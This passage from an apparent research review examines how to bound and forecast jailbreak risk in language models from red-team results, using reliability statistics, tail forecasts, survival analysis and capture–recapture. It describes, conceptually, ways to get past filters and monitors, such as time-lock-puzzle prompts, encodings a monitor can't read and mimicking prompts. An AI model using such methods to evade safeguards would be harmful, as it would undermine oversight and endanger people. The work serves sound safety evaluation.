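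A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a development method succeeds next time at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) if it has succeeded n times out of n and one starts with no opinion about its success rate. After five robust models in a row, the sixth would have a 6/7 chance, or 86%, of being robust, assuming it resembles the others.

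The prior can also include some chance that no jailbreak exists. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) study how failure-free operation raises the probability that a program is perfect, but only for programs simple enough that perfection is possible. Suppose an evaluator gives a 10% chance to perfection and a 90% chance to a rate of one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. After 3,000 hours without a jailbreak, the chance of perfection rises to 69%. If the alternative is one jailbreak per 10,000 hours, it rises only to 13%. A test of this length is therefore good evidence against frequent jailbreaks, but it barely helps distinguish rare jailbreaks from none.

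### When attackers don't resemble the testers

Both calculations assume that the future resembles the test. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases that are statistically representative of real use. This is hard even when ordinary users run into faults by accident, and harder with attackers, who look for faults on purpose and change what they do when they fail. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, which explores the analogy between a system failure and a security breach, calls its approach "somewhat tentative".

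One can write the attackers' rate of success as

λ_attackers = r × λ_tested + λ_new

where λ_tested is the testers' rate with the methods they used, r is how productive an attacker's hour is compared with a tester's, and λ_new is the rate from methods the testers didn't use. The 3/T bound applies only to λ_tested. If attackers are ten times as productive, they need only 300 hours, not 3,000, to reach the 95% chance of a break. If they are a tenth as productive, 3,000 hours give them only the 26% chance. The test puts no limit on λ_new.

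| Assumption | What breaks it | Real risk compared with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use the testers' methods | New methods and stronger attacking models | Higher, by an unknown amount |
| An attacker's hour is worth a tester's hour | More skill or automation | Higher |
| | Less skill, less access, or account bans | Lower |
| The rate stays constant | Attackers learn from their failures | Higher |
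| | The testers have used up the easy ideas | Lower |
| Hours are independent | Attackers pool partial findings, or testers repeated each other's work | Higher |
| The system stays the same | A good patch | Lower |
| | A bad patch, a looser filter or a new tool for the model | Higher |
| Testers recognise every success that matters | An attacker needs less than the test's standard required | Higher |

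The first assumption matters most. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the Zero Energy network had survived GPT-5.6 Sol, before a new kind of attacker broke each one. More hours from the earlier attackers might not have revealed either weakness.

Some evidence about how attackers learn comes from ordinary computer security. *Conference Report*, which covers a 1996 meeting on computer assurance, describes an experiment in which students tried to break into a system. The times between breaches looked exponential and averaged four hours, which is what a constant breach rate would produce. But *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, which also draws on intrusion experiments, proposes three phases in which attackers first learn about the system, then try standard attacks, and finally have to invent new ones. Under this model, success is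 unlikely in the first and last phases.

This pattern could make the 3/T bound too low or too high. If each of the 183 bounty participants had spent ten hours learning, only about 2,900 of the estimated 4,720 hours would have gone into serious attempts, and the bound would rise by about 60%. But the hourly success rate may drop after the standard attacks have failed, so later attackers could need longer than the formula predicts.

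Shared findings are a problem because testers usually share less with each other than outside attackers do. Bounty hunters compete for prizes, so they have reason to keep promising ideas to themselves, whereas after release people can build on each other's partial successes. In an extreme case, 100 testers might each spend 30 hours on the same well-known tricks. Their 3,000 hours would then count for little more than 30, and the bound would be 0.1 per hour rather than 0.001.

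Changing the model can invalidate earlier hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount, and that only another long period without failures can restore confidence. Strictly, a developer who retrains a classifier on the last day of a 3,000-hour test has tested the released system for zero hours. Most of the earlier evidence probably still applies if the change was small, but nobody has a good way to measure the size of a change to a language model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading "within days or weeks". They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when an important assumption no longer holds.

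### What the rare findings reveal

The 3/T bound uses only the number of hours and the fact that nobody succeeded, but testers usually learn more than that. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) shows how to use some of the extra information by treating software testing like a survey of insects in a rainforest. Each test input is an insect, and each distinct behaviour of the program is a species. If an ecologist keeps catching species for the first time, there are probably many others left to find.

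The Good–Turing estimate puts a number on this:

chance that the next input reveals a new species ≈ f₁ ÷ n

Here n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of species that have appeared exactly once. The formula works because any input, had it come last, would have revealed a new species only if no other input belonged to its species. This is true of a fraction f₁ ÷ n of the inputs.

Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images, and counted each path through the code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found no crash, but it had seen 447 paths only once. The estimated chance of a new path on the next input was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, with 95 such paths in 124.8 million inputs, it was about 0.8 in a million. Böhme calls this figure the residual risk. A first crash would count as a new species, so the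 figure is an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

Applying the rule of three to the crashes alone would give about 0.05 in a million after 12 hours, roughly 150 times lower. The Good–Turing estimate is more cautious because it allows for a crash on any new path. That seems sensible for a fuzzer that builds further inputs from each new path, since its future inputs won't be quite like its past ones.

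The estimates were sometimes too low. After a day, Böhme's method estimated that the fuzzer had found about 98% of the paths it could reach, which implies a total of roughly 5,200, but by the end of the week it had found 5,392. In another forecast, made ten minutes into the run, the method predicted that the share of program statements covered would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to the way the fuzzer adapts. The estimates also apply only to inputs that this fuzzer could generate, so a different fuzzer might reach code that this one never would.

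*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) stresses that the framework doesn't depend on a particular programming language, testing objective or way of generating tests, so a red team could try something similar. Suppose two teams each make 2,000 attempts on a model, and each finds 60 kinds of partial bypass but no universal jailbreak. The first team saw 20 of its 60 kinds only once, while the second saw only one kind just once. The first team's next attempt has about a 1% chance of revealing a new kind, compared with 0.05% for the second. Both would report "no universal jailbreak found", but the first team stopped while it was still finding new kinds of bypass.

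The difficulty is deciding what counts as a species. A fuzzer assigns each input to a path automatically, but a person has to judge whether two jailbreaks with different stories are the same kind. If the team splits the categories finely enough, every bypass is unique and the estimate is useless. Human testers also follow promising leads instead of sampling at random. The estimate is therefore better as a sign of whether the team stopped too early than as a probability in a safety case.

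### The rising cost of the next discovery

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how discoveries grow with computing power in almost 300 open-source programs. They found that each additional bug discovered within a fixed time required a multiple of the machines needed for the previous one. Doubling the machines, however, let the fuzzer find the same bugs as before in half the time.

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's fuzzers, running on 25,000 machines, have stopped finding bugs. Google then uses 100 times as many machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 100 times more machines than Google's enlarged fleet would find at most about five more. If the attacker had only twice as many machines as that fleet, Böhme and Falk put the chance of finding another critical bug at about 15% or less. This looks too low, because five bugs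 per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling, which would make the chance a little over half.

Their model has the same form as ASR@k, with bugs in place of forbidden requests. Littlewood and Strigini also saw diminishing returns from testing a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

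This is fairly good news for a developer who searches first with a large budget and fixes what it finds. An outsider who repeats the same kind of search with a hundredth of the computing power will mostly look where the developer has already looked. OpenAI's 700,000 GPU-hours probably gave GPT-5.6 some of this protection.

But the exponential growth in effort applies to a fixed fuzzer, and attackers can switch to a better method. Repairs are also less complete in language models, because a retrained filter may still let some variants of an attack through, whereas a programmer can often remove a software bug entirely. And an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak is not deterred by the much greater effort of finding a second or third.

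### Proofs that some attacks exist

Theorists have tried to settle, without relying on tests, whether a language model can be made impossible to misuse. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery et al., 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, for every unwanted behaviour a model has some chance of showing, there is a prompt that brings it out.

They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

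P = α × P_bad + (1 − α) × P_good

The weight α is the share of the badly behaved source before anyone writes a prompt. It may be tiny but can't be zero. The proof also requires that the bad source behaves badly after any prompt, and that its text differs from the good source's by at least a certain amount, β, with each sentence. (β is a lower bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are.)

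An attacker can then write a prompt that looks like the bad source's own text. Each sentence multiplies the odds that the bad source is speaking by about e^β on average, and after enough sentences the bad source dominates. A prompt of this length is sufficient:

number of sentences = (1 ÷ β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

Here ε is how close the model's average behaviour must come to that of the bad source. With α at one in a billion, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the necessary prompt is about 2.4 sentences long. Training that makes α a thousand times smaller adds only 0.7 of a sentence. A protective instruction at the start of the conversation also lengthens the necessary prompt, but doesn't prevent the attack.

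Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 models with behaviours such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, and about three sentences of prompting were enough to bring out the targeted behaviour in one model. Since they couldn't extract the bad source from the original model, they trained a copy to behave badly and took their prompts from that copy. The experiment supports the mechanism, but expressing an unwelcome attitude is very different from giving accurate weapons instructions. If the instructions aren't in the model, no prompt can bring them out. The theorem also covers only the model itself, not the protections a developer could add, such as filters and account bans.

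*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) addresses the filters. Its main theorem depends on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic device that lets someone seal a message quickly but forces anyone opening it to do a set amount of computing. An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle, inside a prompt that looks innocent. The model has enough computing power to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve it or even tell the prompt from a harmless one.

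The theorem holds if time-lock puzzles exist, but it proves only that some models are impossible to protect this way. Ball and colleagues construct such a model and concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that security flaws that once seemed equally artificial have led to real thefts, including a 2016 theft of over $60 million from a system built on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The same weakness appears in a less exotic form when attackers use an encoding that the model understands and its monitor doesn't, which UK AISI has warned about.

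A second theorem covers filters on the model's answers, including filters with more computing power than the model. It concerns harm that is hard to recognise in the text, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. Ball and colleagues accept that filtering is easy where harm is easy to recognise. Weapons instructions in plain language seem closer to the easy case, at least for a filter with enough expertise. The results apply only to filters that treat the model as a black box, so they don't rule out the monitors of internal activations that Anthropic and OpenAI now use.

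Neither paper estimates how long an attacker would need to find a working prompt. Every account has a password that opens it, but the account can still be safe if guessing that password would take a million years. A working prompt may also be hard to find, even if it is short, because three sentences can be written in an enormous number of ways. Wolf and colleagues avoided a blind search by training a copy of the model to behave badly, which is simple with open weights but much harder with a closed model.

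An existence proof shows at most that the rate λ is above zero for someone who searches widely enough. A 3,000-hour test that finds nothing suggests that λ was below 0.001 per hour for those testers. Both results are consistent with an average search time of 1,000 hours or of a billion hours. Existence proofs are still useful for choosing a prior, because they are a reason to give little probability to λ being exactly zero.

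### Why success proves more than failure

Penetration testers have long known that finding a flaw proves more than finding none. *CHECK penetration testing*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares a penetration test to a doctor's health check. A high blood pressure reading shows that there is something to treat, but a normal one doesn't rule out other illnesses.

A working attack proves that a weakness exists, whatever other attackers can do, but a failed attempt shows only that particular people, with particular knowledge and tools, didn't find one in the time they had. Jisc's *Penetration testing*, guidance from a British technology body for education, distinguishes testers who know the internal network from those who start with no knowledge of it. If testers without that knowledge fail, a former employee may still be able to break in. A clean result can also become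 outdated even if the system doesn't change. Digital NSW's *Test and verify security*, advice from the government of New South Wales, notes that secure technology can become insecure when someone publishes a new vulnerability.

How much a failed attack proves depends on how likely the testers were to succeed if the system was weak. Suppose a model is equally likely to be weak or strong, and strong models always survive the test. If the team breaks 90% of weak models, its failure lowers the chance that this one is weak from 50% to 9%. If it breaks only 10% of them, its failure lowers that chance only to 47%. A success by either team would raise the chance to 100%. The fixed attacks on GPT-5 Mini are an extreme case, because they failed with or without a defence and so gave no evidence that the defence worked. Red teams that report finding nothing should therefore report how often they have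 broken comparable models with the same effort.

A test that finds nothing can be convincing evidence when the testers have a strong record and there is a separate reason to expect the system to hold. *The HACMS program* describes how the researcher John Regehr used random programs to test C compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. The tests found 325 bugs across various compilers. The makers of one, CompCert, had mathematically proved that most of it was correct. About six years of processor time revealed none of the middle-stage errors in CompCert that the tests had found in every other compiler. The bugs found in CompCert were in a part its makers hadn't verified and in their model of the hardware.

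## How can evaluators extrapolate beyond their own budget?

Red teams usually record which requests got past the safeguards and how often, and evaluators can use these records to forecast what a larger attack would achieve. Engineers do something similar when they estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a few decades of river levels.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

A model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries will almost always look safe in a test that asks each question once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses three methods to estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the query produces the harmful answer.

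Evaluators can estimate the probability of a harmful answer in three ways. The first takes the least compute and requires access to the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. The tester multiplies these probabilities along a particular harmful sentence, without waiting for the model to write it, but this misses answers that give the same information in other words. The second method measures only the probability of one telling keyword after the tester has supplied the start of the answer. The third samples many answers and counts how many contain the keyword, which is closer to what an attacker would see but takes much more compute.

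Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest p, so the forecast concerns only those. Each p becomes a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other records, says that the largest of many independent values tends to follow one of three families of distribution, under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, which makes the upper tail a straight line:

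log(share of queries scoring above s) = a × s + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

score at 1 in n = −(log n + b) ÷ a

and converting it back with p = e^(−e^(−score)) gives a forecast of the highest p among n queries. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in queries divides −log p by the same factor.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the most dangerous has p = 1 in 10,000 while the tenth most dangerous has p = 1 in a million. (The real method uses all ten highest values, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.) Using base-10 logarithms, −log p is 6 for the tenth most dangerous query, which marks the top 1%, and 4 for the most dangerous, which marks the top 0.1%. Looking at a group of queries one-tenth the size therefore divides −log p by 1.5. If the pattern holds, the most dangerous of 10,000 queries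 will have −log p = 4 ÷ 1.5 = 2.67, so its p will be about 0.2%.

| Queries | Highest p | Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one answer per query |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 74% |

The last column is larger because it adds up the small risks from all the queries. A test that sent each of the 1,000 queries once would have found nothing 99.9% of the time, but the forecast from the same data is a probable failure within a million queries. Jones and colleagues also forecast how many queries have p above a given threshold. In this example, only about one query in 2.4 billion would produce the harmful answer more than half the time.

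A forecast can also depend heavily on a few measurements. In this example, if the highest p in the test had been 3 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about 6% instead of 1.7%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method's forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value forecasts, and forecasting too low is the more dangerous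 error.

Increasing the number of test queries to 1,000 reduced the average error to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, which suggests that a few large errors account for much of the average.

Those results mostly concern the probability of one exact sentence. A smaller test sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for up to 10,000 queries, and the forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. In three out of four cases where no query in the evaluation reached p = 50% but a later one did, the forecast had also been above 50%.

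The method can also help a red team decide how to use a limited compute budget. Jones and colleagues used it to forecast whether a red team would find a more dangerous query with an attacking model that uses little compute per query, or with fewer queries from a model that uses more. The forecasts were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time.

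The main limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew the later queries from the same source as the test queries, while real attackers change their queries when they fail. They also never forecast beyond about a thousand times the number of queries in the test. They expect that reaching billions of queries would only mean extending the line a little further, but nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

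*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) starts from this kind of forecast and fine-tunes the model to make its tail risk easier to predict. This could make a test more informative, although a predictable model may still be unsafe.

### Using an unsafe copy to measure rare answers

Sampling is a slow way to measure a small p, because an answer with p = 1 in 10,000 appears on average once in 10,000 samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that such answers are common enough to matter. The researchers put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 samples. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

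To measure such probabilities faster, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activations towards compliance. They sample answers from the copy and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated p = average of [P_original(answer) ÷ P_copy(answer)] × h

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and the copy is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write each harmful one. The estimate for the original is (250 ÷ 500) ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. In their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy.

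They also had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to jailbreak the target. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one wording therefore gives little idea of the risk from a persistent user, who will try several.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst p among the other 70%, and the forecasts closely matched the actual values. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the unseen queries probably closely resembled queries in the test set. The method also requires the model's weights, and they tried it only on small models answering single questions. Some of its estimates were below one in a billion, far too small to check by sampling.

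### Forecasting ASR@N from a few attempts

The methods so far forecast what happens when the number of queries grows. An evaluator may instead have a fixed list of forbidden requests and want to know how many will break after many more attempts at each. Feng and colleagues start with the number of successes for each request after n attempts, and find the Beta distribution that makes those counts most likely. Its parameter α sets how fast the share of unbroken requests shrinks, and their most accurate forecast is

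1 − ASR@N = (1 − ASR@n) × (n ÷ N)^α

Suppose that 60% of requests break within 100 attempts and α is 0.3. The unbroken share falls from 40% to 20% after 1,000 attempts and to 10% after 10,000. Solving the same formula for N gives the number of attempts an attacker needs to reach a target share. Breaking 95% of the requests would take about 102,000 attempts per request, or about 3,200 if α were 0.6.

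Feng and colleagues checked the forecast on 12 combinations of attack, target model and grader, running every request 10,000 times to get the true curve. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which extrapolates each request's observed success rate separately, was off by 12 points. It treats every request without a success as unbreakable, so its forecasts are nearly always too low. The more accurate method also forecast too low in nine of the 12 cases, and its largest error was 6 points. These forecasts did well, but they cover only a tenfold increase in attempts.

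*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why extending a straight line from the early part of the curve, as earlier researchers often did, is risky. All the points on the curve come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are noisier than others. The early slope may also differ from the later one. In the paper's tests, such lines sometimes forecast success rates above 100%.

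They also fit a Beta distribution, but give each new attempt to the request with the fewest successes so far, because easy requests provide little information about the far end of the curve. In simulations, Feng and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of attempts, making about ten attempts at each of many requests gives a better estimate of α than making many attempts at a few. An evaluator could combine the two approaches by starting with many requests and then concentrating on the hard ones.

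These forecasts assume that the chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next. Kazdan and colleagues say this excludes adaptive jailbreaking. They couldn't check success rates below 1 in 10,000, and they say leading developers need to forecast several orders of magnitude further than they did.

The Beta distribution can also have the wrong shape. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, a curve fitted to 100 attempts gave a 55% success rate at 100 attempts, but the measured rate in the same data was 67%. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and others very rarely, and a single Beta distribution couldn't represent both groups. The paper drew no conclusion about larger numbers of attempts. Anyone using these methods can also compare the fitted curve with the measured success rate before extrapolating.

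Grading errors also add up over repeated attempts. Suppose a grader wrongly marks one refusal in 1,000 as a success. After 1,000 attempts at each request, about 63% of the requests will seem broken even if the model never gave a harmful answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a case in which repeating unchanged requests had a 100% success rate under a check that only looked for words of refusal, 50% under a better grader, and 42% in an informal manual review. A forecast based on the first grader would have been badly wrong, however good its statistics.

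### When many requests have no success

Feng and colleagues allow for a plateau by letting a share π of the requests be unbreakable, so ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. Evaluators can't determine π from the counts alone. The table gives forecasts for 10,000 attempts, based on an invented test of 100 requests with 100 attempts each.

| Requests without a success | ASR@10,000 if all of these are unbreakable | ASR@10,000 if none are and α = 0.3 |
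|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 97% |
| 40 | 60% | 90% |
| 80 | 20% | 80% |
| 100 | 0% | α can't be estimated; up to 95% by the 3/T bound |

The gap between the two forecasts grows from 7 points to 60 as more requests go without a success. In the last row, all 10,000 of the evaluator's attempts failed. By the 3/T bound, the success rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, and if every request had that rate, 95% of them would succeed within 10,000 attempts each.

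Feng and colleagues also give a confidence interval for ASR@N, calculated from the uncertainty in α. If α in the second row could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, the interval would run from 84% to 94%. But the interval is valid only if the Beta distribution is right and no request is unbreakable, so it doesn't cover the possibility that the success rate levels off at 60%. A report that gives only the interval would make the forecast look much more certain than it is.

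The best way to check for a plateau is to make more attempts on the unbroken requests. If 30 of the 40 break within the next 1,000 attempts, the evaluator can rule out a plateau at 60%.

### Including the searches that failed

When evaluators estimate time-to-jailbreak, they can use survival analysis to include the people who gave up. They count an unsuccessful 40-hour search as "longer than 40 hours", which statisticians call a censored observation. Medical researchers use the same method when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

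The standard Kaplan–Meier estimate multiplies together, for each time at which someone succeeds,

1 − (successes at that time ÷ testers still searching)

Imagine ten testers looking for a universal jailbreak. Three find one, after 5, 12 and 30 hours. The other seven find none and stop, two after 10 hours, two after 20 and three after 40.

| Hours | Still searching | Successes | Estimated share still without a jailbreak |
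|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 12 | 7 | 1 | 77% |
| 30 | 4 | 1 | 58% |

The three successful testers needed about 16 hours on average. But the ten testers together worked 227 hours for three jailbreaks, or 76 hours per jailbreak. By the survival estimate, 42% of similar testers would succeed within 30 hours, and more than half would still be searching after 40.

The calculation assumes that people who stopped would have been as likely to succeed later as those who continued. This is reasonable if they stopped because their contract ended, but not if they had run out of ideas, so a red team should record why each search ended.

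The estimate also covers no time beyond the longest search. Forecasting success at 400 hours requires an assumption about how the rate at which the remaining testers succeed changes over time. If 42% of testers have succeeded by 40 hours and the rate stays constant, more than 99% would succeed by 400 hours. If the rate steadily falls as testers use up their ideas, the figure could be 82%. If the remaining testers lack some necessary skill, it would stay at 42%. A sample of ten testers is too small to distinguish between these possibilities.

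*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses survival curves to measure how soon an automated attack first jailbreaks an AI agent, counting attack strategies tried rather than hours. It also summarizes each curve by the area under the share of tests broken so far, which is larger when jailbreaks come earlier. This helps to compare two agents with the same final attack success rate.

Survival analysis has been proposed for human testers' hours, but nobody appears to have published one for a language model, and the available data may be too rough. Sharma and colleagues used survey answers from 69 participants to calibrate their estimate of the hours spent on Anthropic's closed bounty. That can give a reasonable total for the programme, but a survival curve needs each person's hours and result.

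### Estimating what two teams both missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. If nearly all of the second catch is marked, few fish escaped the first. The same calculation, called capture–recapture, can be applied to two red teams that work separately on the same model:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

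Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of bypasses that each team found, and m is the number that both found. If the teams found 24 and 19, with 9 in common, the estimated total is 49. They found 34 different bypasses between them, so about 15 remain. With only 4 in common, the estimate would be 99, with 60 still to find.

Software engineers have used this method on faults in program designs since the 1990s. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that the first such study covered 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of faults, so it couldn't show whether the estimates were right. The paper also shows that if one list is complete and only 80% of the items on the other are matched to it correctly, the estimate will be 25% too high.

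Telling whether two jailbreaks are the same is as hard as sorting them into kinds. In the example above, missing three of the nine shared bypasses would raise the estimate from 49 to 70.

A bigger problem is that red teams tend to look in the same places. Suppose a model has 20 well-known weaknesses that every team finds and 200 obscure ones that each team has a 5% chance of finding. Two teams would each find about 30, with about 20 in common, and the formula would give a total of about 45, when the true total is 220. The overlap would make the search look almost finished even though the teams had missed most of the obscure weaknesses. If teams deliberately divide the work, they share few findings and the estimate comes out too high.

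With more teams, evaluators can use Chao's lower bound, which *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) discusses as a way to estimate what a sample has missed. In its simplest form it is

total ≥ number found + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

where f₁ is the number of bypasses that exactly one team found and f₂ the number that exactly two found. If several teams find 40 kinds between them, 16 by one team only and 8 by two, the estimate is at least 56. This could show that a search is incomplete, but a low result couldn't show that it is finished.

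As far as published work shows, capture–recapture is also untested on jailbreaks. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses synthetic data to study when the method works on incomplete logs of AI agents. It cites VSAT, a system that applies the method to language models' security audits of web applications. Those audits are closer to red teaming but still concern flaws in ordinary software. Even an accurate count of the remaining bypasses would not show how hard they are to find or how much harm each could do.

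### Giving testers access instead of time

Evaluators can also make the test easier than a real attack. They can give testers the model's weights, show them which filter blocked a request, switch off part of the defence or exempt them from bans. If the testers still fail, outsiders with less access will probably fail too, at least with a similar amount of work. If the testers succeed, the developer has to show how much harder the attack would be for a real attacker without that help.

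*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) gives the best evidence that access to weights is informative. Its attacks change the model itself or its internal representations, for example through a little extra training. Models vulnerable to these attacks also tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks that the researchers had held back, including UK AISI's unpublished ones. Attacks that retrained the model often matched or exceeded the success rate of the prompt attacks, so they gave a conservative estimate of the risk from prompting.

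A cautious estimate can still be too high to be useful. If a little retraining removes the refusals from every model, the estimate is 100% for all of them, and the developer doesn't learn how long an outsider would need. Tampering with the model also doesn't test the separate classifiers around it.

Extra information is harder to convert into time. One could write

equivalent outsider hours = g × tester hours

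and measure g by giving similar teams the same task with and without the information. If teams that see the classifier's verdicts typically need 8 hours and the others need 40, then g is 5, and 100 fruitless hours with the verdicts would count as 500 without them. Nobody appears to have published a value of g for a modern model. Nasr and colleagues' comparison of attackers with and without knowledge of a defence measured success rates, not hours. The value would also depend on the attack, since verdicts may not help at all if it needs a new idea.

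Evaluators who test a weakened defence also need to know whether its layers fail together. Suppose testers try the same requests against three layers separately, and 10% get past each one. If the failures are independent, 0.1% will get past all three, but if the same unusual encoding gets past every layer, the figure could stay at 10%. Developers can check this by running the successful attacks against the complete system. Attackers may then adapt to that system, so the test should give them time to do so.

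Angell and colleagues' method is the most exact way to extrapolate from a weakened model to the original, because it uses the ratio between the two models' probabilities of writing each answer. No such ratio exists for a human attacker who has lost some privileges.

To estimate the effect of bans, a developer could use the logs of testers who are exempt from them, though this too is only a proposal. If the log has the time of every attempt and every flag, the developer can replay it under the real rules and see when each account would have been closed, which would be more informative than saying that a ban was likely. But real attackers would be more careful than testers who know they can't be banned, so the replay would probably overstate how many accounts an attacker would lose.

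### More of the same attack, or a new one

The methods need different data, and only some of them have been tested on language models.

| Method | What it needs | What it forecasts | How far it has been tested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value fit | p for 100 to 1,000 queries | The worst p and the total risk among many more queries | Up to about 1,000 times the test size | Relies on ten values and similar later queries |
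| Sampling from an unsafe copy | Model weights and a grader | A small p for one query | Checked down to about 1 in 10,000 | Can't be used by outsiders on closed models |
| Beta fit | Successes and attempts for each request | ASR@N | From 100 attempts to 1,000 by Feng and colleagues | Requests without a success; attackers who learn |
| Survival analysis | Each tester's hours and result, including failures | Share of testers who succeed by a given time | Not on testers' hours | Needs extra assumptions beyond the longest search |
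| Capture–recapture | Matched findings from independent teams | Number of bypasses still to find | Not on jailbreaks | Teams try the same familiar tricks |
| Extra access | Privileged testers and a way to convert their results | A cautious estimate for weaker attackers | Weight access predicted held-back prompt attacks | No measured conversion from access to time |

These forecasts all work best for additional effort of the same kind, such as more queries from the same source or more hours from similar testers. None of them predicts a new kind of attack. Panfilov and colleagues' capability-gap curves can account for a stronger attacking model, but only if it uses methods they have already measured.

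*Depth, Not Breadth* shows how badly a forecast based on one attack can underestimate the risk from a new one. Against an open model with a published defence, a known attack succeeded on 3% of requests, with 100 attempts at each. A new combination of two known attacks succeeded on 67% with the same number of attempts, or 24% when only answers with usable details counted. The known attack worked about 3 times in 10,000 attempts, so even if all the requests were equally easy, it would have needed about 3,700 attempts at each to reach 67%. Even a perfect forecast for the known attack would therefore have missed what someone could already do with 100 attempts per request.

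Access to weights comes closest to an exception, because with it researchers predicted prompt attacks that they hadn't used to make the prediction. But those attacks already existed, and it is unknown whether the relation holds for methods not yet invented.

Evaluators can at least measure how often new attacks have proved earlier forecasts wrong. A developer could save a copy of a model, forecast its resistance using only the attacks known in January, and compare that forecast with the copy's actual resistance to the best attack known in July. Doing this for several models would give a rough idea of how much to allow for new attacks. The estimate would be too low if attackers started inventing attacks faster, which seems likely now that coding agents can search for new attack algorithms.

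## What may developers and governments claim from a bounded test?

A developer needs more than an accurate forecast of time-to-jailbreak to claim that a model is safe enough to release. It also has to estimate who would try to jailbreak the model, how long they would keep trying, and how much harm they would do if they succeeded. For example, a jailbreak that takes twenty weeks to find would put off most people with a grudge but hardly slow down a state.

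A safety case combines these estimates in one argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the model can't do the dangerous thing even without safeguards. In a control case, the model could do it, so the safeguards have to stop people from using it that way. Only a control case depends on how long the safeguards withstand a red team.

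### From jailbreak hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through a control case for an imaginary developer that wants to show its assistant adds no more than a threshold amount of expected harm, measured for example in deaths per year. The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

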